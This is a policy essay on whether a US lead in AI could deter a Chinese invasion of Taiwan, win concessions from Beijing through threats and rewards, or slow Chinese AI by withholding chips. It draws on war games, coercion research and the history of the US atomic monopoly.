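A public war game is the most useful baseline. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) simulated a Chinese landing on Taiwan in 2026, running the game 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Players moved their forces in turns of about half a week, and fixed rules determined the results of combat. The researchers used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate China's capacity to ship troops, and based the effects of missiles partly on published performance data. Three runs used the assumptions they considered most likely, and the others changed some of these. Most runs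 covered about three weeks of fighting. The defenders succeeded if Taiwan kept its autonomy.

In two of the three base runs, the Chinese troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days without taking a major city. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it. China lost at least 90 percent of its amphibious fleet each time, and 138 large ships on average. The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every base run, along with 7 to 20 other large warships and between 168 and 372 aircraft. Taiwan lost its entire navy and about half its air force.

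Cancian and colleagues give these averages for the different sets of assumptions:

| Assumptions | Chinese troops ashore at the end | Area they held | Length of campaign | US aircraft lost | US ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 30,000 | 2,600 km² | 14 days | 270 | 17 |
| Favouring China | 43,000 | 6,240 km² | 21 days | 484 | 14 |
| Favouring the defenders | 22,000 | 780 km² | 7 days | 200 | 8 |
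| Taiwan fights alone (one run) | 165,000 | The whole island | 70 days | None | None |

*The First Battle of the Next War* concluded that an invasion would probably fail under four conditions. Taiwan had to resist, American forces had to join within days and at full strength, Japan had to let them fight from US bases on its territory, and the United States needed enough long-range anti-ship missiles that could be launched from the air. The first three are largely matters of political will. In the wargame where Taiwan fought alone, Chinese armour reached the presidential palace after ten weeks. An AI lead cannot make Japan allow combat missions from those bases, though it might make a Japanese government more confident of being on the winning side.

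Some improvements in technology helped much more than others. In the runs that favoured the defenders, superior American pilots and stealth fighters made little difference, because the two sides fought mostly with long-range missiles and few aircraft fought each other. The share of missiles that hit their targets made a large difference.

The researchers assumed that an interceptor stops an incoming missile 70 percent of the time. Ships fire two at each missile, so 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. After further attempts at interception, about 5.6 percent of subsonic missiles hit. The United States fired its whole stock of about 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles in the first week of every base run, which would produce about 25 hits at that hit rate. In some runs the researchers raised the hit rate to 25 percent, close to the 27 percent that missiles have achieved against alert, defended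 warships since 1967. The same stock would then produce about 112 hits, which would take about 2,000 missiles at the lower rate.

If AI could coordinate missiles and decoys well enough to close even part of that gap, the effect would be like adding many more missiles. AI could do the same for China's missiles, but the higher rate hurt China more in the games because it had more ships exposed.

The researchers had little historical evidence about cyberattacks, so they gave them only modest effects, making them "significant but not magical". For example, the American side could cut the power to some Chinese ports and reduce their capacity by 20 percent for one turn. AI that is much better than people at hacking might do more, so this assumption probably needs revision most.

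### From a model to a force

The most detailed ideas for using AI around Taiwan involve drones. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) adapts this idea into a plan for Taiwan's own forces. About 80 km offshore, long-range drones in the air, on the surface and under water would start damaging Chinese ships and using up their interceptors. Between 40 km and 5 km from the beach, sea mines would slow the landing craft and funnel them towards one-way attack drones. Short-range drones would attack anything that got closer.

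China's shortage of landing craft makes the plan more promising. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, its navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, whereas the Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. Chinese ships would have to cross repeatedly, and each ship sunk would leave fewer for later trips.

AI would help most when China jammed radio links and satellite navigation. A drone that had lost contact with its pilot would have to recognise a ship and steer towards it by itself, using whatever small, cheap processor it carried, because it could not reach a data centre. A lead in the largest models may therefore matter less for the software on the drone than for design work or the defence of Taiwan's networks. If ship recognition above a certain accuracy adds little, being a year ahead of China in frontier models may not help drones sink many more ships.

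Taiwan also has to acquire the drones. Its government asked for a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (US$38.7 billion) over eight years, but legislators limited it to NT$780 billion (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*). They kept the money for American missiles and artillery but cut the mass purchase of drones (Lariosa 2026, *Taiwan Budget Calls for $6.6B for Attack Drones, Unmanned Surface Vessels*). In June the cabinet proposed a separate plan for up to 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 drone boats.

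On 27 August Taiwan's legislature passed a drone procurement bill that capped spending at NT$240 billion (US$7.56 billion) (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap (update)*, 2026). By early September the cabinet was asking for another NT$145.7 billion for drones and missiles, among other things (Singsit, *Taiwan seeks $4.6bn supplementary defence budget for drones, missiles*, 2026). The argument in Taipei was about money and party politics, and a better American AI model would have done little to settle it.

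Pettyjohn and Campbell write that drones are expensive to make in Taiwan because manufacturers have to avoid Chinese parts. They also think that Taiwan's forces train too little with drones and have no clear idea of how to combine them with other weapons to defeat an invasion. Without that, they argue, even a large arsenal would not be an effective force.

American forces have a similar problem with missiles. According to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, the 2026 war with Iran used up many of the long-range missiles that a war over Taiwan would need. Several types take about three years to produce, and some interceptors take more than four. Taiwan is also waiting for about $32 billion of American weapons. AI might speed up design work, but expanding a missile factory can still involve buying land and getting permits.

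Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is shorter than the production time for many of these missiles. If American engineers used a new model to design a much better missile, China could have an equally good model before the first missile left the factory. If the lead lasted, the engineers could keep producing newer designs, but each missile would arrive years after the model used to design it.

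Anthropic argues that a government can field new AI capabilities, such as autonomous targeting and swarm coordination, in "weeks, not years". This is plausible for software updates to existing drones. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a much slower process, in which general-purpose technologies take years or even decades to spread and a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them. Both can be right, because Taiwan might be able to improve the software on 200,000 drones within a month, but only if it already had the drones.

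China's armed forces are adopting AI too, and Anthropic reports that they are already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. According to the Modern War Institute essay, which is mainly about nuclear forces, AI is likely to help find forces but also to help hide them, for example by faking satellite images and improving decoys. An invasion fleet could hardly hide its crossing, but decoys could make it harder to tell which ships carried the troops. The essay warns that any advantage in this contest may be brief and hard to assess at the time.

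### What Beijing can see

A force can deter an invasion only if Beijing knows about it, though a secret force may still defeat one. Drones are fairly easy to show off. Lariosa reports that in June 2026 operators used the American company Anduril's Altius attack drones against targets at sea for the first time. Chinese planners can learn something about the drones from an exercise like that, but much less about how well the software would cope with heavy jamming.

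Progress in AI itself is even harder to observe. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe there had been a test. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect superintelligent AI. Beijing may therefore overestimate or underestimate the American lead. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

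Secret weapons also involve a trade-off, which Green and Long describe in *Conceal or Reveal?* Suppose American hackers find a flaw that would let them switch off the radars of a Chinese landing fleet. Chinese engineers can repair the flaw if Washington reveals it. But if Washington keeps it secret, Chinese planners will assume that the radars work, so the flaw will not deter them, although it may help to win the war.

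Green and Long think states have more reason to reveal secret capabilities than most scholars had supposed. In a long peacetime rivalry, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the rival may struggle to counter it. A lead in AI might meet both conditions. A software flaw is useless once engineers repair it, but a model that keeps finding flaws can supply another. Washington could then advertise the model and keep the flaws secret. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines this kind of partial openness, and its cases include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

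Claude Mythos Preview shows how this might work. Anthropic released the model to selected partners in April 2026 and said it could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The analyst could be impressed by the capability without knowing of any particular attack Americans could make on China.

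This quotation is thin evidence for deterrence, because it gives one analyst's reaction and Anthropic chose it to support its case for a lead. Somebody alarmed about hacking may still expect Chinese troops to get across the strait, and the alarm may just lead China to repair its networks and build a similar model. Publicity can also help a technology spread. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the risks of diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article. Defensive use also removes openings for attack, because American hackers can no longer exploit a bug that Firefox's developers have fixed.

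### Who would fight, and how

Even if Beijing knows what the United States could do, it may doubt that an American president would go to war for Taiwan. Washington has long declined to say whether it would defend the island. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that President Biden repeatedly said it would, while President Trump has been more equivocal and has accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip industry.

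The likely losses make this doubt more reasonable. Cancian and colleagues estimate that in three weeks the United States would suffer about half as many casualties as in twenty years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. They warn that China might risk an invasion if it thought Americans would not accept such losses.

AI could make an American promise to defend Taiwan more credible by putting fewer Americans in danger. It could also make the promise less important if Taiwan had enough drones to stop a landing by itself. Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to operate the drones partly because American forces based elsewhere would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so they would have fewer of them.

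The drones would have to make up a large shortfall. In the run in which Taiwan fought alone, its coastal missiles sank 34 ships in the first ten days, about 16 percent of China's amphibious ships and the same share of their escorts. By then, China had destroyed the launchers or Taiwan had run out of missiles. With American help, the defenders sank at least 90 percent of the amphibious fleet in every base run. It is uncertain whether 200,000 drones could close most of that gap, but they would at least attack the ships on which the invasion depends.

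All of this is deterrence by denial. An AI lead could also support deterrence by punishment, such as a threat to disable China's banks or power grid if it invades. That threat is harder to believe because China could retaliate, and its nuclear weapons limit how far the United States could safely go. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI will not change this because nobody could properly test a strike meant to disarm a nuclear power. The defender could also respond with decoys, systems cut off from any network, or other ways of delivering its weapons.

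Cancian and colleagues advise planners not to count on even conventional strikes against the mainland, since the president might forbid them for fear of escalation. Threatening cyberattacks as punishment is also difficult, because the attackers would have to hide the access that makes them possible. The threat of economic sanctions is more credible, but Chinese leaders may think taking Taiwan is worth the cost.

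By contrast, AI could plausibly help with denial. Beijing could comply without losing face, since it would only have to keep not invading. The defenders would not need to threaten any target in mainland China. China's ships would have to cross open water under observation, while Taiwan could scatter cheap drones around the island. AI would only have to make success too uncertain for Chinese leaders to stake their rule on it, and Cancian and colleagues think a failed invasion might destabilise that rule.

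China could also put pressure on Taiwan with a blockade, which its coast guard could start by boarding merchant ships far out at sea. Drones that can stop landing craft near the beach may not be able to protect those ships. CSIS's *Report Launch* discusses a separate set of 26 war games about a blockade. If Beijing concludes that an invasion would fail, it may find a blockade more attractive.

### What Beijing would want in return

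Assurance here would require a promise not to attack China, and Beijing would also have to believe that Taiwan will not become formally independent while it waits. A strong drone defence could make this harder to believe, because Taiwan could declare independence at less risk if it were safe from invasion.

As Pettyjohn and Campbell note, the Trump administration's 2025 National Security Strategy addresses this worry by opposing unilateral changes to Taiwan's status. A later president could drop that policy, but Beijing can at least see from it what China would get for not invading. Amodei's proposal to weaken autocracies from the inside gives Beijing less reason not to invade, because the proposal would apply whatever China did about Taiwan.

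The choice of weapons can help too. A drone with a range of 80 km cannot cross the 170 km strait, so it threatens an invasion fleet without threatening Chinese cities. Long-range missiles would be more useful in a war, but Beijing would have to take into account that they could also hit the mainland.

### How a crisis could escalate

Pettyjohn and Campbell expect an invasion to begin with attacks in space and cyberspace on Taiwan's satellite links, networks and navigation signals. If the defence relied on AI, China would have even more reason to start there, because blinding the sensors and cutting the data links could leave thousands of drones unable to find targets. Some of those satellites and networks would probably be American, so China could end up attacking the United States at the start of the war. Washington, fearing this, might want to act before it lost those systems. Both governments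 might have to decide quickly, without knowing whether the other had already decided to fight.

Showing strength during a crisis could add to the danger. The base scenario in the war games began with two American carriers off Okinawa, sent there to deter an attack. Cancian and colleagues partly blame this deployment for the heavy American naval losses and warn that forces sent forward in a crisis make tempting targets. A drone defence that will be much stronger in three years may likewise tempt Beijing to attack before it is finished.

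The search for ships could also make China worry that its nuclear forces are vulnerable. Sensors and software that track vessels around Taiwan might help find Chinese missile submarines, or Beijing might fear that they could. China might then put its nuclear forces on alert, and Washington could mistake the alert for preparation to use them.

A quick defeat of the landing might keep the war smaller. Players in the runs that favoured the defenders thought those runs were the least likely to escalate, because China lost quickly and had few troops ashore to rescue. But the game did not include decisions to escalate, so this is only the players' opinion. Drones that could find ships without satellites or distant data centres would make the opening hours less dangerous, because China would gain less by attacking the satellites and data centres first.

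## Forcing concessions from a rival state

Most of the essays' goals for China, apart from deterring attacks, would require Beijing to give up something it values. The smallest concessions would be cooperating on AI safety and offering better trade terms. Limiting how the state uses AI against its own citizens would be a larger one. The largest would be ending its competition with the democracies or, in Amodei's most ambitious passages, changing its political system.

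### What Beijing would have to give up

Governments routinely bargain over safety rules and tariffs. Chinese officials who agree to report AI accidents or buy more American soybeans can expect to keep their positions. Limits on AI repression would be harder for the Chinese Communist Party to accept, because it would lose tools it uses to find and silence opponents. If it stopped competing with the democracies, it would lose the means to resist their later demands. Political reform could end its rule.

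*Coercion, Survival, and War* examines thirty crises since the Second World War between the United States and much weaker states. It attributes American failures partly to demands that a government could not accept without endangering its own survival. In such cases *b*, the gain from defying, is very large. Increasing *c*, the threatened harm, may not help much, because a ruler who expects to fall after complying has little more to lose by refusing. The book also suggests that Washington makes such demands because a refusal makes it politically and diplomatically easier to go to war. Chinese officials might therefore wonder whether a US demand for political reform was meant to be refused.

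The two sides may also disagree about how large a demand is. Biddle traces several American failures to the belief that a goal Washington considers limited will look limited to its target. North Vietnam did not see the American goal as limited, and it increased the sacrifices needed for victory until the Americans were no longer willing to make them. Washington might consider a ban on some kinds of facial recognition modest, while Beijing might see it as the start of something much worse.

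Checking compliance is a separate problem, and it does not simply get harder as the demands get larger.

| Concession | What outsiders could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on AI safety | Published models, incident reports, attendance at talks | Models that a company keeps to itself |
| Better trade terms | Customs records, purchases, tariff schedules | Informal pressure on foreign firms |
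| Limits on AI repression | Procurement notices, leaks, accounts from exiles | What the police do with their software |
| An end to the competition | Warships, bases, missile silos | What a data centre is computing |
| Political reform | Elections, opposition parties, a free press | Relatively little |

Trade is easy to measure, but that does not guarantee compliance. In January 2020 China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, and trade statistics showed that it fell far short. Repression is much harder to measure, because police can use the same camera network to search for a thief or a dissident, and an inspector could not tell which by looking at the cameras.

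A target also suffers if nobody can check its compliance, because it cannot prove that it deserves relief. This helps explain why Saddam Hussein saw no way out of sanctions. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book on coercion, Iraq destroyed its weapons programme after the Gulf War and let inspectors in, but would not be fully open about the past.

### How often threats have worked

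The most direct evidence on compellence comes from *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011). It collects 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. It excludes vague warnings, threats between states already at war, and demands that a target accept the loss of something the threatening state had already seized. The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4 percent.

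The states with the most power did not have the best results.

| Circumstances of the threat | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger outspent the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not outspend the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear-armed challenger, non-nuclear target | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised troops or staged manoeuvres | 162 | 50.0% |
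| No display of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Pauly cites other counts in which compellence also failed more often than it succeeded. American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method, and stronger states in general have achieved their compellent aims 36 percent of the time.

These findings do not show that a weaker military would improve a country's bargaining position, because Sechser reports simple associations and does not adjust for other differences between the episodes. Weak states may make threats only when success is unusually likely, while strong states can risk threats that are more likely to fail. Strong states may also make larger demands.

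The episodes are also rather unlike an American attempt to use an AI lead to win concessions from China. Only 20 of the 242 pairs of challenger and target were between major powers. Every threat involved military force, so the figures do not cover sanctions or the withholding of technology. The figures give reason to doubt that greater power brings more compliance, but they cannot be used to estimate the odds that such an attempt would succeed.

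### Counting victories and counting concessions

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear superiority is an exception. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Neither side wants a war, but the one that will tolerate a higher chance of it can make the other back down. A state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less if war comes, so it can tolerate more risk, even when both sides could retaliate after a first strike. Using 20 crises from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, he found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win.

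Sechser and Fuhrmann, writing in the same journal issue, studied more than 200 compellent threats and found no such benefit. Nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time and non-nuclear states more than 30 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann give two reasons. Nuclear weapons are a poor way to take something, because an attack may ruin the thing in dispute. Carrying out the threat would also bring a huge international backlash, and a coercer can seldom persuade anyone that it would accept that backlash to get something it has usually lived without for years.

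The two studies differ mainly because they count different things. Kroenig counts crises that a state won, and a state can win by keeping what it has. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a success only when a state demands a change and the target complies. Kroenig treats the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American victory, although the United States did not make China give up anything. The United States sent an aircraft carrier and other ships, and China did not attack, so the outcome was at most a success for deterrence. Kroenig also counts the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 as a victory for the side with more warheads, although the Soviet Union achieved it by sending an army.

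They also compare different pairs of states. Kroenig asks whether a state with a larger arsenal beats one with a smaller arsenal. Sechser counts a nuclear advantage only when one side had the bomb and the other did not, so the Cuban missile crisis falls under "no nuclear advantage" even though the United States had many more warheads than the Soviet Union.

Sechser and Fuhrmann object that the superior side won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they liken to a coin flip. The comparison is a little unfair to Kroenig, because nobody won eight of the other ten, and the side with fewer weapons won alone only twice, over the Berlin Wall and Angola. But with so few cases, a different judgement about two or three of them could change the result. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed the same crises and found that a state's ability to keep its weapons safe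 from a first strike mattered more than having more of them, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from that finding too.

In a blog debate about the two articles, Kroenig argued that Sechser's data must be faulty because weakness looks like an asset in some tests. He found this absurd and cited the old saying that the strong do as they will and the weak suffer what they must. A reader pointed out that the saying comes from the Athenian ultimatum to Melos, which the Melians rejected. After this attempt at compellence failed, Athens used brute force, killing the men and enslaving the women and children.

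Another contributor, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, noted that standard models of bargaining predict no link between power and the success rate of threats. A stronger state may simply ask for more, until its demand is about as likely to be refused as a weaker state's smaller one. If so, nuclear weapons could bring larger concessions without bringing more frequent ones, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates would not measure the difference. The same could be true of AI. This is probably the best reason not to conclude too much from the low success rates.

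In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) use declassified records to examine what leaders thought during four crises that supporters of superiority often cite. They conclude that the leaders found superiority irrelevant at best and sometimes a source of dangerous pressure. They criticize its supporters for expecting weapons suited to deterrence to extract concessions. Their paper argues against a policy, and leaders may not know or admit everything that influenced them, but the records can provide evidence of leaders' reasoning that a table of wins and losses cannot.

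The disagreement over whether nuclear superiority helps states win crises may last, because nuclear crises do not all work alike. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that these differences explain why results change with the choice of cases and methods. The dispute matters less for American AI policy than it first appears because, even if Kroenig is right that superiority helps, many of the victories he counts went to states defending what they already had. Those cases are better evidence on whether superiority could keep China out of Taiwan than on whether it could make China change its laws.

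### The cost of the next demand

Pauly attributes the poor record of strong states to what he calls the assurance dilemma. Whatever a coercer does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. Moving an aircraft carrier towards a coast shows that a government is serious, but also suggests that it may attack even if the target complies. The move therefore raises both *p*, the chance of harm if the target defies, and *a*, the chance of harm if it complies.

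American officials seem to give much less thought to coercive assurances than to threats. Pauly counted both in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats.

Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a government that gives in to a threat may acquire a reputation for giving in and face further demands, even if the coercer withholds the punishment as promised. The coercer could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser argues that military strength makes states more likely to underestimate how much a concession would damage their target's reputation, so they offer too little.

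He illustrates this with the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted Finnish land to move the border farther from Leningrad, and offered a larger area of Soviet forest in exchange. The trade looked fair on a map, and Finland was vastly outnumbered. The Finns still refused, partly because they doubted that Stalin would stop there, and the Soviet Union invaded.

The compliance condition needs one more term to include this. Let *f* be what the target expects later demands to cost it if it gives in now. The extension is only an illustration and does not come from Sechser's model. Complying now costs *a* × *c* + *f*, so the target complies when

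(*p* − *a*) × *c* > *b* + *f*

In the earlier example, *b* is 20, *c* is 100, *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.1. The left side is 40, which was enough to make the target give in when it considered only the present demand. Now suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that giving in will lead to further demands, to which it would lose 50. Then *f* is 30, the right side is 50, and the target refuses.

The coercer could increase the threatened harm to 130, which raises the left side to 52, just enough to overcome the target's resistance. But if the target sees the extra power and concludes that more demands are 80 percent likely, *f* rises to 40 and the right side to 60, so the target still refuses. It would take fewer resources to persuade the target that this demand is the last. If the target put the chance of another demand at 30 percent, *f* would be 15, the right side would be 35, and the original threat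 would work.

The value of *f* would vary greatly with the concession demanded. China could buy more soybeans this year and still refuse to buy more next year, but giving up weapons or a large part of its AI industry would make it less able to refuse any later demand. A demand to stop competing is therefore harder to accept than an equally expensive trade deal.

Japan's experience in 1941 shows how *f* can grow during a negotiation. The United States had supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil and cut it off to restrain Japanese expansion. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions on 28 August, and President Roosevelt responded six days later by adding two conditions. In November, when a deal again seemed possible, Washington made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that they would never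 get the oil back whatever they did, and chose war against a country they knew was much stronger. Pauly relies on Dale Copeland's reading of the talks, and accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain the choices of a fanatical, militaristic government.

Giving in does not always leave a state worse off later. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that a state facing several threats may do well to appease one challenger and save its strength for the others. China has other rivals and an economy to manage, so its leaders might sometimes make a small concession to Washington in return for less pressure. This would make *f* smaller, or even negative, but probably only for concessions that leave China about as strong as before.

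### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949, and some American leaders expected this monopoly to bring concessions. It lasted twice as long as the 24-month lead at the top of the range Anthropic hopes for.

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. He wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet troops occupied. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the meeting ended without an agreement. In December Stalin agreed to let a few opposition politicians into the two governments, but by the end of 1947 the communists had full control of both countries.

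In June 1946 the United States asked for much more. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work everywhere and send inspectors. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. Stalin would have had to open his country to foreigners and abandon his atomic programme while the Americans still had their weapons. He would have had only an American promise to rely on, so both *a* and *f* were high. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb first, and the talks ended without agreement.

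The 1946 Iran crisis is better evidence that the American nuclear monopoly was useful. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past a March deadline for withdrawal, but left by May under American pressure. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, though historians have found no record of it. Iran had also promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, so Stalin may have thought he was getting it in return for withdrawing. Iran's parliament later refused to ratify the concession.

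In June 1948 Stalin closed the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for nearly eleven months and ended it only after an airlift had supplied the city through the winter. Fear of the bomb may have helped deter him from shooting down the transport planes, but it did not compel him to reopen the roads.

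The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to destroy the Soviet programme or force Stalin to obey, for several reasons. It had about 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. In 1949 a committee of American officers judged that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself force a Soviet surrender or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb in the early 1950s, so action did not seem urgent.

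Many officials also thought the idea was morally wrong. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that Preble and Ruiz cite as an early appeal to "atomic superiority", rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

The monopoly therefore brought small concessions at most, and it did not get the Soviet Union to give up its own bomb. Supporters of an AI lead could fairly answer that 50 bombs, which Washington was reluctant to use, were never the overwhelming advantage they have in mind.

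### A more usable weapon

AI might avoid both of the problems that Sechser and Fuhrmann find in nuclear threats. A government could use it to seize or disable something without ruining it, for example by switching off a port for a day and then switching it back on. Such limited, reversible harm would provoke much less backlash than a nuclear attack, so the threat would be easier to believe. Better intelligence could also help a coercer see whether the target had complied.

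This argument has some merit, and the nuclear record alone is not enough to refute it. One reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, argues that even nuclear coercion might work in more circumstances than they suggest, since a state with enough at stake may care little about a backlash. If Washington came to think that AI would decide which country ran the world, its threats might be more believable than those in the dataset.

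Armies and air forces are usable too, but in Sechser's data, the states that outspent their targets on them got their way less often. Making a weapon easier to use also doesn't assure the target that conceding will prevent further threats. If American hackers could stop a Chinese port with little effort or risk, Chinese officials would have to expect them to do it again over the next disagreement. A threat that is so easy to carry out may not even show much resolve, because a government can make it over matters it would not fight for.

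The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows that a usable weapon can achieve little without assurance that complying will end the harm. Hackers linked to North Korea locked 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The harm was already done and the ransom was low, but victims had no good reason to think that paying would get their files back. Pauly reports that after a week only about three hundred had paid, just over 0.1 percent. Criminals are easier to distrust than governments, so this rate doesn't show how often a state would comply.

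China's nuclear weapons also limit how much harm the United States could threaten. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of nuclear crises, argues that coercing a nuclear rival with conventional force should rarely work. The pressure has to hurt more than the concession would, without making the rival's leaders think their survival is at risk. A demand about tariffs may leave a fair amount of room between those two limits, but a demand for political reform leaves almost none, because the concession itself would put the leaders' survival at risk.

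All these objections assume that China could still retaliate. An AI advantage large enough to disarm China completely would remove that threat. But the United States would then have little need to coerce China, and China would have as little reason to trust American promises as it would under Aschenbrenner's proposed deal.

### Rewards, and whether to believe them

The entente strategy threatens China but also offers it a share of AI's benefits, and a reward can make up for a weak threat. If the target values the reward at *r* and thinks it has a chance *q* of receiving it, *q* × *r* is added to the left side of the condition. In the example with *f* at 30, the threat fell short by 10. A reward worth 30 would make up the difference if the target thought it had a better than one in three chance of getting it.

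How much China would value the reward depends partly on how long it would otherwise wait for similar AI. If its developers are 18 months behind, access to American AI gives it the benefits 18 months earlier. That could be worth a great deal, particularly if the AI is curing diseases, but it is much less than the whole value of the technology.

The other difficulty is that China may not believe the promise, because a company that provides AI as an online service can cut a customer off at any time. The promise would be easier to trust if the democracies handed over things they could not take back, such as drug formulas or chips. But chips would help China catch up, eroding the American lead that makes the offer persuasive. Washington may therefore be least willing to give the rewards that are hardest to take back.

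The United States has a mixed record of keeping such bargains. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after American and British officials spent months persuading its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, that they would not attack him once he disarmed. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the United States left the agreement in 2018. Chinese leaders know about both cases. But Pauly points out that Iran made its deal only four years after Qaddafi's fall, so a reputation for breaking promises does not rule out every agreement.

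The Iranian negotiations also illustrate Pauly's advice to separate demands. American negotiators kept their nuclear demands, and the sanctions tied to them, apart from their complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy. Washington could similarly offer to lift one restriction in return for, say, regular reports of serious AI accidents, without linking the offer to Taiwan or human rights. Vague pressure makes such deals harder. A War on the Rocks article on sanctions against Russia warns that without clear demands, a target may assume that no concession will be enough.

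An assurance can also matter more than a reward. To end the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Pauly cites evidence from Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was ready to settle for the promise alone, but admits that this is a minority view among scholars. If it is right, Beijing might care more about a credible promise not to undermine the party than about early access to American AI.

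Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks a state should use pressure to get results that would also benefit its rival. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he argues that advanced AI could design defences strong enough to keep both sides safe, and ways for each to check the other without learning all its secrets. Governments may fail to pursue this because they don't believe it is possible, because their armed forces are organised around winning, or because they fear the other side will cheat. Pressure could help them overcome these obstacles.

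Drexler prefers warnings, in which a state points out what will happen anyway, to threats, in which it promises to do harm that it might otherwise have no reason to do. He thinks the dangers of an unrestrained arms race are frightening enough without an added punishment. A state that received such a warning would not have to wonder whether the other side was bluffing. It would also have less reason to expect endless further demands, since the agreement would leave it secure.

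Drexler illustrates the choice with rough numbers. If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the loser gets −100. By these numbers, a state should cooperate unless it is more than 97.5 percent sure of winning, the point at which a contest is also worth 95 on average. A state would still gain slightly by cheating if the other disarmed, so the agreement depends on the defences and inspections working as well as he hopes, which nobody has yet shown.

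On these numbers, a very large American lead could also hinder cooperation. An American government that was 99 percent sure of winning would expect a payoff of 98 from a contest and 95 from cooperation. Chinese officials who knew this would have good reason to doubt that the United States meant to keep the agreement.

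## Slowing a rival's AI by withholding chips and models

Withholding chips slows Chinese AI developers whether or not Chinese officials believe what Washington says. A developer without enough chips trains smaller models or takes longer to train large ones. It also runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to make training cheaper, and it has less capacity to run its finished models. But withholding chips requires the cooperation of many people outside China, including Dutch makers of chipmaking equipment, Malaysian data-centre owners and American companies that would prefer to sell.

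### Where the supply chain leaks

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Chinese chipmakers cannot get the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but they can still get some older deep-ultraviolet machines and have them serviced. Anthropic wants to close that gap. China also cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI processor fast enough to avoid leaving it idle.

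The Dutch company ASML makes the key lithography machines, so Washington needs Dutch help. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how the US government claimed authority over ASML's equipment, which relies on some American technology, until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

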